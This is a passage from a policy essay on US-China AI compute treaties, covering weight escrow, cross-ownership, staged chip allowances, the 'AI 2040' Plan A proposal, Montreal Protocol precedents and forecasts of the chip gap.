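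Escrow would protect China's access to American models. Developers would leave an encrypted copy of each model's weights in a neutral country, and an independent body would release it to China if the United States cut off access without good reason. A precedent is the reserve of low-enriched uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019 for members that lose their normal supply. It holds enough to run a large reactor for about three years.

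A model in escrow would lose value as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, after two years China could train an equivalent with a ninth of the original compute. Developers would have to deposit every new model, though a strict cap would slow the loss of value by delaying better models. China would also need enough chips to run whatever it received. Somebody would have to decide when the United States had broken its promise. A complete shutdown would be obvious, but China might not notice if an American company gave it a slightly weaker model than other customers got. China could also provoke a dispute to get the weights.

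Under cross-ownership, Chinese investors would own shares in American AI companies and Americans would own shares in Chinese ones. Dennis and colleagues discuss a related idea, a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally. The payments would grow with the industry, so China would gain if American companies pulled ahead and would have less reason to sabotage them. To withdraw the benefit, Washington would have to seize or freeze property, and Beijing could do the same to American investors.

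However, governments do freeze each other's property. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. The threat of retaliation might not deter governments either, especially if AI had made them as rich as Patell and Guest imagine. Shares would also bring China dividends but not necessarily any say over how the companies used their models, and the US government would almost certainly refuse to let Chinese shareholders vote on that.

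China's best protection would be to keep enough engineers, chip factories and working laboratories to resume its own AI programme if the United States stopped sharing benefits. That would cost more than relying on American AI and make it easier for China to break out of the cap. But an American government that expected to keep its promises would have less reason to object to this fallback.

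## Staged allowances that let China catch up first

Having its own chip factories would protect China against broken American promises, but under a freeze it could use them only to replace worn-out chips. A staged allowance would let China use them to add compute. The United States would stop adding compute when the agreement starts, while China would keep building until it reached an agreed level or date. This would give the American lead an end date, unless the schedule stopped China short of parity. If the agreed level is 75 units, the result is the same as an equal cap at the American level, but the schedule also sets how fast China gets there.

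### Catching up in models and in chips

If the treaty set the training ceiling at the compute used for the best American model, Chinese models could catch up in about a year, as they do in Gan's model. If American companies also had to publish their methods, China would probably need less time. The United States would keep all its chips, and it could still run five times as many copies of an equally good model as China could.

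The gap in chips, about 10 million H100-equivalents, would take years to close. But letting China catch up in chips is easier to reverse than letting it catch up in methods, because chips wear out. A cautious American negotiator might therefore offer chips in stages and hold back the methods. A Chinese negotiator would want the methods early, since they would still be useful if the deal collapsed in its second year.

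### A schedule with numbers

Suppose the United States stays at 75 units, the rest of the world stays at 10, and China starts at 15 units and grows by 40% a year. The last column shows how long China would need to train the forbidden model from the earlier example, using all its chips. The United States could train it in four months throughout.

| Year | China's units | China as a share of the US | World total | China's breakout time |
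|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20% | 100 | 20 months |
| 1 | 21 | 28% | 106 | 14 months |
| 2 | 29 | 39% | 114 | 10 months |
| 3 | 41 | 55% | 126 | 7 months |
| 4 | 58 | 77% | 143 | 5 months |
| 5 | 75 | 100% | 160 | 4 months |

China reaches parity towards the end of the fifth year. Growth of 40% a year is modest by recent standards: by Pilz and colleagues' figures, the leading AI supercomputers became about 2.5 times as powerful every year. But China would still need to add about a million H100-equivalents in the first year and about three million in the fifth, on top of replacements. The Institute for Progress thinks the January 2026 rule on H200s could allow about as many chips as China would need in the first year. The fifth year's chips would require a much more generous rule or much better Chinese factories.

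The next table shows how many years China would need at other growth rates and under limits of 60% or 80% of the American level.

| China's growth per year | Stops at 45 units (60%) | Stops at 60 units (80%) | Stops at 75 units (parity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The timetable depends more on China's growth rate than on the final share it is allowed. If China's compute grows 40% a year, reaching full parity takes only a year and a half longer than reaching the share Japan accepted in 1922. At 10% a year, which might be all China could manage if export controls held, parity takes 17 years, and a Chinese official could fairly call the schedule a freeze with a promise of later parity. The two governments would therefore have to negotiate over chip sales and chipmaking tools as well as the final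 share.

They would also disagree about what ends the stage. If it ends after five years, the United States gains by delaying export licences, because China would have only 24 units by then at 10% growth. If it ends when China reaches 75 units, China can take as long as it likes while American companies wait. A fair compromise might be a date that moves later whenever Washington withholds promised chips.

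The starting figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's compute, or about 5 of its 15 units. If China declared only the other 10 and grew by 40% a year from there, it would reach parity in six years instead of five. China would therefore have some reason to declare its smuggled chips if Washington agreed to count them and punish nobody. It would also have a reason to declare chips it did not have, so inspectors would need to verify the count before the schedule began.

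### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed plan that lets China catch up is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a prediction and ended badly. *AI 2040* instead describes what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. The group assumes that the American government always chooses well, but tries to portray every other government realistically.

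In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a deal that starts with a pause. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models, probably with inspections to check that data centres only run existing ones. Training resumes after long negotiations.

Meanwhile the two governments take joint control of the chip supply. Alexander (2026), who wrote parts of the scenario and is sympathetic to it, describes how this would work in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check compliance. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two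 to develop. Alexander adds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that buyers would also need permission to resell chips.

The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. This looks optimistic for China, because 1.5% of its present stock is only about 40,000 H100-equivalents and smugglers have probably brought in several hundred thousand. But a Chinese government that wanted the deal could order companies to declare those chips. The group calculates that if it hid 1.5% of its compute instead, a secret project would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive advantage.

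When training resumes, every frontier company has to publish its algorithms and give others access to its models, a rule the scenario calls "Total Research Transparency". Companies keep their model weights private, because a secret project could use released weights and anyone could remove their safeguards. Developers in China and everywhere else would get American methods for free. One of the plan's contributors defends the rule in the discussion of the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, arguing that more companies in more countries would then have frontier AI, which would make it harder for any single group to dominate.

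The ceiling on capability applies to both the US and China, and Alexander writes that they would raise it at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as good as the best human experts, and use it for several years to work out how to make more capable AI safe.

Compute keeps growing throughout. The group prefers to improve models with more chips instead of better algorithms, partly because algorithms leak to secret projects more easily. A very large model that reasons in readable text is also easier to monitor than a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read.

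All this new compute would be dangerous if either government cheated, so the plan puts each country's new data centres within reach of its rival's army. China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips to prevent their capture. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running.

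### How much compute China would get

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought gives the plan's figures. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's compute, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040, the United States has 35%, China 20% and everyone else 45%. China therefore goes from having a tenth as much compute as the United States to a little over half as much, though Davidson says that it "nearly catches up." Plan A brings the two countries much closer to parity in methods than in chips.

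Plan A also differs from a strict staged allowance because the United States never stops building. The world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By 2040, the American stock would be more than 4,000 times its original size and the Chinese stock 25,000 times. American companies would find this plan far easier to accept than a five-year halt.

A Chinese official would compare the 20% with what China could expect otherwise. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11% of world AI compute today, measured by power use, and assumes about 15% by 2031, in line with unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. It gives Europe 5% and the remaining countries 11%, which leaves the United States about 69%, or 4.6 times as much as China. The dates differ, so the comparison is rough, but China's share would be only five points higher under Plan A. Most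 of China's gain on the United States comes from the growth of third countries, which halves the American share. A Chinese government that expected 15% would probably welcome the plan, but one that expected 40% would need to be very worried about the race to accept it.

### Why a tie would favour the country behind

The AI Futures Project thinks China would agree because it shares the United States' reasons to fear uncontrolled AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. In the passages that hardlyworking1 quotes, the United States has a significant lead in AI capabilities by 2029, and its compute advantage will widen that lead.

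Suppose the race has only one winner, and each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute. China, with 15 of the 90 units, would have a one-in-six chance of winning, so it would gain from a tie that guaranteed it half the prize. The United States would be giving up a five-in-six chance for the same half, so it should accept only if racing might destroy the prize, for instance because nobody could control the winning system. The argument also depends on Chinese leaders believing that they are behind and will stay behind, which is in dispute.

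Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan fails because Washington would be most likely to refuse the concessions that would attract Beijing, which are access to algorithms, time for Chinese firms to catch up and a place near the frontier. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

Even Plan A may offer China too little. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that a commentator called Yishan thinks China could plausibly accept equality but never a deal that enshrined American superiority. Beijing might well see a split of 35% to 20% as such a deal. Mowshowitz replies that if Yishan is right, the two countries probably can't reach an agreement, because even a wise American government couldn't offer equality at the outset without getting a lot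 in return. He doesn't rule one out, though, since many agreements looked impossible until shortly before governments signed them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has plenty of detail on monitoring and destroying compute, but almost none on how the governments would decide what anyone may use it for. If each increase in the allowances needs both governments' consent, either can stop the process. A deadlock would hurt China more, because it would be stuck at whatever share it had reached.

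Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have already used a staged limit to bring China into a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had to start cutting first. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay each step by ten years to meet their "basic domestic needs".

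Under that limit, China, with about 1.1 billion people, could use up to 330,000 tonnes a year, roughly as much as the whole United States used at the time. China was using only a small fraction of that, so it could grow to about the American total, though not to the American level per person, before the main restrictions applied to it.

China still didn't sign. Its officials, like India's, wanted help paying for the safer substitutes, which companies in rich countries had developed. In June 1990 governments meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven donor countries and seven recipients sit on the fund's executive committee, and any decision put to a vote needs a majority of each group.

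The London amendment also recognised that developing countries could meet their obligations only if they received the money and technology. A country that didn't receive them could notify the other members, who then had to meet to consider its complaint before they could start proceedings against it for breaking the limits. A compute treaty could copy this clause almost word for word, so that China's final limit would be postponed if the United States held back the chips in the schedule.

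The schedule worked fairly well. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses in 1996. Developing countries froze their consumption in 1999 and had until 2010 to end it. China became the world's largest producer in the meantime, then shut down almost all of its production in July 2007, two and a half years early.

In 2016 the Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced the older chemicals and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment has three main timetables.

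| | Most rich countries | China and most developing countries | India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and a few others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years that set the baseline | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| First limit | 10% cut in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 | Freeze in 2028 |
| Last limit | 85% cut in 2036 | 80% cut in 2045 | 85% cut in 2047 |

By 2016 China had a much larger economy than in 1987 and was the leading maker of HFCs, but it still got the developing countries' timetable. When the Senate approved the amendment in 2022, it voted 96 to 0 to instruct the State Department to seek China's removal from the list of developing countries. A staged allowance for compute would face the same resentment as China approached parity. It would be easier to defend if China's obligations depended on its measured compute rather than on a status it could keep after outgrowing it.

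The comparison with CFCs fails because compute affects military power. CFCs were used in refrigerators and hairspray, so China's increased use of them did not make the United States less safe from attack. Extra compute could help China's army plan operations or find flaws in American software. The ozone schedules also ended near zero for every country, so China's growth in use was temporary. A compute schedule would leave China permanently stronger relative to the United States, which is why it appeals to Beijing and worries Washington.

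Cheating is also more dangerous with compute than with ozone-depleting chemicals. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, began to rise again around 2013. Scientists reported the increase in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China a year later. China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. The ozone layer could tolerate five years of undetected cheating, but in the running example, a country that has reached 75 units can train the forbidden model in four months.

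### More countries able to break out

A schedule that ends in parity gives China the same ability to break out as the United States. This helps balance power, but it doubles the number of governments that could start a very fast race. Davidson thinks Plan A makes the problem much worse because it spreads compute and methods among many companies and countries. He compares it to stopping a fire outside a city and then building huge structures of dry wood inside the walls.

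In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times as fast. By 2033, with a hundred times the compute, it would be 25 times as fast, and by 2040 about 600 times. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat could also use every algorithm that the joint authority had banned as too dangerous. A government that feared another was about to cheat would have a reason to cheat first.

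A comment under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* disputes the speed, because a week-long experiment takes a week however many chips researchers have. To fit a year's progress into a day, they would have to get around nearly every such delay at once. That is a good reason to doubt the figure for 2040, but a year's progress in two weeks would still be alarming, and the objection doesn't change how many countries could try.

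A strict staged allowance adds much less compute than Plan A because the US holds back at the start. The danger of a faster intelligence explosion is therefore far smaller, though still real. In the 40% schedule, the world's compute grows by 60%. By the AI Futures Project's rule, this would make an explosion about 1.4 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take almost nine months. China's own stock would be five times as large, so an explosion using only Chinese chips would be about three times as fast as before.

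Plan A relies on the threat of destruction to prevent cheating, and Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. If the United States cheated, fear of retaliation would discourage China from destroying American data centres, just as it discourages nuclear attacks, because China would lose its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. China might decide that it would lose less by joining the race. It would have very little time to decide, and the United States could copy its models elsewhere before the attack. If other countries were involved and some European data centres were within reach only of China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

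China might also hesitate because Plan A keeps some compute in "cold storage", safe from destruction, and divides it in the old proportions of 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for the rest. After a round of destruction, the American advantage over China would go from 1.75 to one back to ten to one. Davidson uses this to show why China might not punish American cheating, but it also weakens the plan as an answer to permanent inferiority, since a collapse would undo most of China's gains in chips. The United States would be very unlikely to wreck most of its own economy just to regain its lead. But a Chinese negotiator would surely ask for a larger share of the cold storage, and American officials would be reluctant to agree because their share is their best insurance.

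A reader commenting on Forethought's site argues that good enough verification would solve most of these problems. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, makes a narrower claim in a supplement that hardlyworking1 summarises. He thinks the extra data centres are worth building only if secret projects are a serious danger and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. Nobody has shown that the last two conditions hold. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but also make an accidental war more likely.

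He leans towards a different plan, which would ban new chips and chip factories and improve AI slowly through better software. This would avoid a build-up of compute, and governments could still add chips later if software proved the more dangerous route. But it would also freeze China's compute at a small fraction of America's. China could match American models if the two countries shared software, but the United States could still run many more copies. The plan that is safest against a breakout is therefore one of the hardest for Beijing to accept. He also thinks governments would find software research harder to police than chips, since they would have to agree on which ideas were dangerous.

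### Leaving at parity

China could also comply for five years, reach 75 units and then leave just as the limit was about to bind it. This is Powell's problem of the rising country. If China kept growing by 40% a year, it would have 105 units one year after leaving and 147 after two. The United States would need time to restart an industry that had spent five years making only replacements. Davidson thinks China's industrial strength could plausibly leave it dominant if Plan A broke down, and that the likely result would be a single global dictator. He still believes the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of this outcome.

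The temptation depends on where the chips came from. If China bought most of them from Nvidia, Washington could stop the next shipment. With a fifth of the original stock failing each year, China would need 15 new units a year just to stay at 75. If Chinese factories had made the chips, they would be producing about 29 units a year by the end of the schedule, including replacements, and could continue without American help. Relying on exports would therefore make the schedule safer for the United States but less safe for China than relying on Chinese factories.

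Negotiators could let China make some of its chips and buy the rest. They could also have China's stock grow by a fixed 12 units a year instead of by a percentage. China would still reach parity in five years, but its chip industry would be smaller when the limit took effect. The difficulty is that its stock would have to grow by 80% in the first year.

China might have little to gain by leaving. It would start a new race with equal stocks but would still face better American chips and TSMC's factories, unless its own industry had also caught up. The MIRI draft makes a departing country give up its large clusters. An exit rule like that would also be fairer at parity, since either country would lose 75 units. Japan left the naval treaties after its rivals refused it equality, so a promise of parity would at least remove one common reason for leaving.

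### Whether the United States would wait

Under a staged allowance, American companies would have to stop expanding their compute while China closed the gap, and any president during those five years could cancel the arrangement. The allowance would deliberately help China catch up, whereas Anthropic says in its May 2026 paper that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage and "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

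Powell's condition gives a rough idea of how dangerous the United States would have to think a race is before it accepted such a deal. On the 40% schedule, its share of the two countries' combined compute falls from 83% to 50%. If each country's chance of winning equaled its share of compute, a deal could hold through that shift only if a race would destroy at least a quarter of the prize. In Gan's illustrative numbers, racing destroys a third of it, by cutting the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 60%. A president who thought racing carried a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 40% would put the loss at only 11%, and would do better to race while the US lead was still large.

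Spreading the shift over several years should help. The balance moves by no more than 8 points in any year, and Washington could check China's compliance before each step. But Beijing would trust the schedule less if Washington could easily stop it.

The United States could also regulate its own companies before reaching a deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he somewhat regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation might be easier to pass first, because many voters want it whatever China does, and that it would make a deal more likely. He was also encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had called the petition reasonable. If American companies were already observing limits,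 the United States could offer China a schedule for joining them. It would have less to bargain with, but China would already know that the United States was willing to stop.

A treaty could also make the wait more bearable by letting the leader grow slowly. If the United States grew by 10% a year and China by 40%, parity would take almost seven years instead of five. American companies could keep building, and the Chinese share would still rise every year. But at parity each country would have about 142 units instead of 75, and the world would have nearly three times as much compute as when the treaty began.

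## Where the positions part, and what the evidence shows

Whether the United States would lose anything by waiting five or seven years for China depends on how the gap in chips would have changed in that time. The American case for bargaining from strength and the argument that China should welcome a freeze both assume that the gap will widen. The Chinese objection is strongest if the gap would have closed without a freeze.

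### Will the gap in chips widen?

The most detailed public forecast is in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire took the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025 and multiplied the speed of each chip by the number each company might make. Outsiders can only guess at Huawei's output, so he used two sets of figures, one at the top of the public estimates and a generous one twice as high.

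| Year | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips | Huawei's chips (generous) | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's (generous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 0.4 million | 0.8 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 2% |

In both cases Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share of compute falls by more than half, ending at 1% with the lower figures. This is because Nvidia also makes more chips, and each new one is much faster, while Huawei's own plans show that its 2026 chips will have less processing power than the best chip it sold in 2025.

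McGuire's forecast has held up so far. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026, under 4%, is close to McGuire's. Feith warns of a 17-fold gap between the best chips, and Anthropic cites 2% for next year. Both figures match McGuire's, so they probably come from this forecast and shouldn't count as separate support for it.

Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, is more optimistic about Chinese factories. He told a House committee in April that analysts expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest chips this year, and that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 chips. Chinese chipmakers had 41% of their home market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Chinese foundries want to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

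But these figures barely contradict McGuire. His lower estimate already has Huawei making a million chips this year and increasing its output fivefold between 2025 and 2027. Cambricon's chips would help, but even if Chinese factories met all these targets, they would probably still fall further behind Nvidia over the next two years.

The disagreement is mainly about the 2030s. Chan thinks the export controls slow China down now but may speed up its chip industry in the long run, because they have pushed the government to replace every foreign tool. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese version of an older type of lithography machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light, though a commercial version is probably years away. If Nvidia's output doubled every year, Huawei's would have to more than triple every year to go from 2% of Nvidia's in 2027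 to equality in 2035. That looks very unlikely without the new machines, and nobody knows how quickly China could scale up with them.

So China's share of compute may well fall for several years before it recovers. Suppose that without a deal it would drop from 15% to 10% by 2030 and then rise to 30% by 2036. A freeze at 15% that ended in 2030 would leave China better off, but if it lasted until 2036, China would have half the share it could have had. A Chinese government with this forecast could sensibly accept a short freeze and refuse a long one.

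The forecast also depends on which chips the US sells to China and whether China buys them. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. That many H200s would also provide slightly more compute than ChinaTalk estimates China has in total. Sales on that scale don't seem to have happened, because Beijing steered its companies towards domestic chips. When China refused an earlier and weaker Nvidia chip, McGuire called it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". A year later, Beijing's reluctance looks more sincere because the chip on offer is much better, unless it is holding out for Blackwell.

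China has the advantage in electricity. McGuire, who thinks chips are America's one clear advantage, says China equals or surpasses the United States in power generation. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them together, which uses more electricity for the same work, and China has enough electricity to do that. But spare power stations don't help China much while chips are scarce. They would matter more if American companies ran out of power. If all 75 American units used as much electricity as the chips in Colossus, they would draw about 19 gigawatts. After three doublings they would draw about 150 gigawatts, nearly a third of average US generation. Newer chips need less, but a power shortage could still stop the gap from widening before Chinese chipmakers caught up.

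The trend in models is less clear. Estimates of the Chinese lag this year include "several months or more" (Chan), 6.5 months (the Institute for Progress) and perhaps eight months (a critic of Plan A). These estimates use different methods, so they don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

A better test is already under way. The Institute for Progress estimates that the lag would be about 13 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models. Chan agrees that copying helps them but points to their published research as evidence that it can't explain all their progress. Washington has now restricted rented chips, and Anthropic says it has made copying much harder. If both measures work and the institute is right, the lag should grow towards a year or more. If it stays near six months, Chinese developers depend less on the United States than most Americans think, and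 the threat of leaving them behind would be much weaker.

### What Beijing believes and wants

A widening gap would push China towards a deal only if its leaders noticed it and cared. The July 2026 essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued to the AI Futures Project that Beijing would probably see Plan A as unnecessary. The essay lists the United States as ahead in AI models, rocket launches and commercial jets, and China as ahead in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and many other technologies. As a confident, rising country, China would need a strong reason to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

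The essay's author doubts that the American lead in AI will last, that an eight-month lead would bring general dominance, and that Chinese leaders would recognise the danger if it did. Fear of defeat would lead Beijing to negotiate only if all three claims were true. If each were 60% likely and they were independent, the chance of all three being true would be about one in five.

The project conceded that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But it replied that the United States would then be more likely to want one, because the side that is falling behind usually has more reason to sign. The critic accepted this point.

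The reply works if China catches up, but not if China is behind and doesn't know it. In that case, the United States would have little reason to offer good terms, and China wouldn't feel threatened enough to accept bad ones. In Fearon's account, this mutual optimism prevents a deal.

The project expects Beijing to agree eventually as the evidence grows. Friedman reports that its FAQ suggests the Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate how important superintelligence would be. He objects that Chinese leaders could understand this and still prefer weaker AI that they control to better AI from a consortium that inspected their research. If he is right, a frightening demonstration of American AI might only convince them to spend more on their own AI.

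A different problem, according to Chan, is that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and public services, and its latest five-year plan makes robots a major priority. But some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about general intelligence, so the country doesn't have a single aim.

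It is hard to tell how much of this is a free choice, since China would have good reason to say it has other goals if it couldn't win at the frontier. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips, though the gap could also mean that they don't care much about the frontier. Chan lists shortages of compute and capital among the reasons for China's approach.

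Beijing's decisions are better evidence. A government that expected AI to transform the balance of power by 2028 would probably buy every good chip it could get. China has instead discouraged its companies from buying H200s, which suggests it cares more about independence in the 2030s than about catching up in the next two years. This is far from proof, because China may also fear hidden backdoors in the chips, and its companies can still rent chips abroad.

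There is also some evidence of doubt among China's leaders. A Jamestown Foundation article shared by the forum user JumpCrisscross quotes Xi asking officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric cars. Xi was complaining about wasteful local investment, and he could still want a few companies to reach the frontier. The article also describes worries among Chinese elites that AI will destroy jobs and fail to produce the promised growth.

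Other evidence suggests Beijing does care about the frontier. Chan compares its chip programme to the Manhattan Project. Chinese officials have also discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*. They would have less reason to do so if they saw these models only as business tools. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* raises a third possibility, that China mostly pursues adoption and releases an occasional large model to keep the United States focused on the frontier. That strategy would require more coordination than Chinese companies have shown so far.

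The answer affects which kind of cap Beijing would mind most. A government that wants AI in every factory and hospital needs many chips to run models but doesn't need to train the best one. It could accept an equal ceiling on training runs, but a freeze on installed compute would limit how widely it could use AI. A government trying to overtake the United States would object much more strongly to the ceiling. If Chan is right, negotiators should expect more resistance to limits on chips than to limits on training.

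Beijing's public statements probably won't settle the matter, since it has reasons to hide both fear and ambition. Its requests in negotiations would be more informative. If it asked for chips that run models well but train them poorly, Chan's reading would look right, whereas insisting on large clusters of Blackwells would probably mean it wants to be at the frontier too.

### What a lead of months is worth

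American officials who won't risk the US lead and Chinese officials who won't accept a freeze on it both think that even a small lead matters a great deal. It would matter most if AI took over the work of AI researchers. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research. One of his reasons is that the length of the programming tasks AI can complete alone has grown exponentially for years. However, the best-known test no longer has tasks long enough to measure the newest models well.

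If automation made research ten times as fast, a country that reached that point six months early would make five years of ordinary progress before its rival got there. More chips would extend its lead. By the AI Futures Project's rule, a country with five times the compute would make progress about three times as fast. If the United States, with that advantage, went from automated research to superintelligence in one year, China would start six months later, take about three years, and finish about two and a half years behind.

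Gan's less extreme assumption makes the United States 2.2 times as fast, so China would finish about 21 months behind. With equal compute, China would finish only six months behind, so most of the gap comes from the difference in chips rather than the present lag in models. These figures assume that China can't copy American work along the way. They show why people who expect automated research care so much about the ratio of compute, even while Chinese models remain close.

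Sceptics don't expect research to speed up like this. Mowshowitz quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who thinks the returns to AI research diminish so steeply that rapid self-improvement is improbable. In that case the leader would slow down as the work got harder, and a follower could catch up. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, but Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would persuade Naam.

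A country also needs to turn better models into wealth or military power. Chan says the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to general intelligence mattered, but China is also competing in efficiency, adoption and robots. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots last year. American companies lead in software for robots and self-driving cars, but Chan thinks they may struggle to match China's production.

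In an example from Alexander, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be nine times what it was at the start. A six-month head start at the American rate would multiply that ratio by only 1.6, so over a decade the difference in growth rates matters much more than who starts first.

Growth that fast would require enormous numbers of robots and factories. China already manufactures more than one and a half times as much as the United States by value, and at Alexander's rates American industry would need about two years to overtake it. But China's factories might let it build robots faster, in which case China could have the higher growth rate. No known economy has grown anywhere near this fast, so the example mostly shows that a lead in models could matter less than the ability to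 build things with them.

A leader might also be unable to use its lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years but didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one country seemed about to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project first. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If the threat is credible, a lead is worth less to the United States, and it would give up less by accepting equal limits. But a government confident in its lead would try to protect its data centres, and a rival might then attack before they were protected.

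In Gan's illustrative payoffs, full strategic control is worth four times as much as survival. If control were worth less than about 2.2 times as much, the United States would prefer equal caps to a race even if racing were no more dangerous than pausing, because racing costs more. Someone who thinks a lead of months matters little should therefore have few objections to parity. But they may also see little need for a cap, since the fast progress that would make a lead decisive also makes the race so frightening.

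Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes that the two camps settle this by agreeing in advance on events that would make everyone more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Each camp could accept this because it would expect events to prove it right. Mowshowitz, who quotes Buterin's posts, likes the idea but doesn't see who could make such an agreement or hold anyone to it.

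But unemployment is a poor measure of whether a lead matters, because AI could automate AI research long before it replaces other workers. A better measure is whether new models arrive faster, and Chinese developers fall further behind, as AI does more of the research at American companies. If Kokotajlo's date is roughly right, this should be clear by the end of 2028, though by then it might be too late to negotiate.

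### Would the promises last?

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives its proposed deal, Plan A, about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% a year. At that rate, the staged allowances would have about a 28% chance of failing within five years, roughly when China would reach parity if its compute grew by 40% a year. If its compute grew by only 10% a year, parity would take 17 years, and the chance of failure before then would be about two-thirds. The 48% is a judgement about a different plan, but it shows why a rising country should worry more about the length of a schedule than about the final share.

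Alexander compares the START nuclear treaties, which together lasted for decades, with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. The START treaties had the Senate's consent, set equal limits for two countries with similar arsenals, and survived several changes of US president. The Iran deal had no Senate vote and restricted only one side's nuclear programme, and President Trump left it in 2018 although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. These two cases give China some reason to want equal terms and a vote in Congress, though they can't prove that equal treaties last longer.

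China has other reasons to doubt American promises. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Any ten-year deal on compute would have to survive at least two presidential elections. Friedman adds that the president couldn't carry out a deal like Plan A alone, because Congress controls the money, and private companies own the data centres and could challenge the deal in court.

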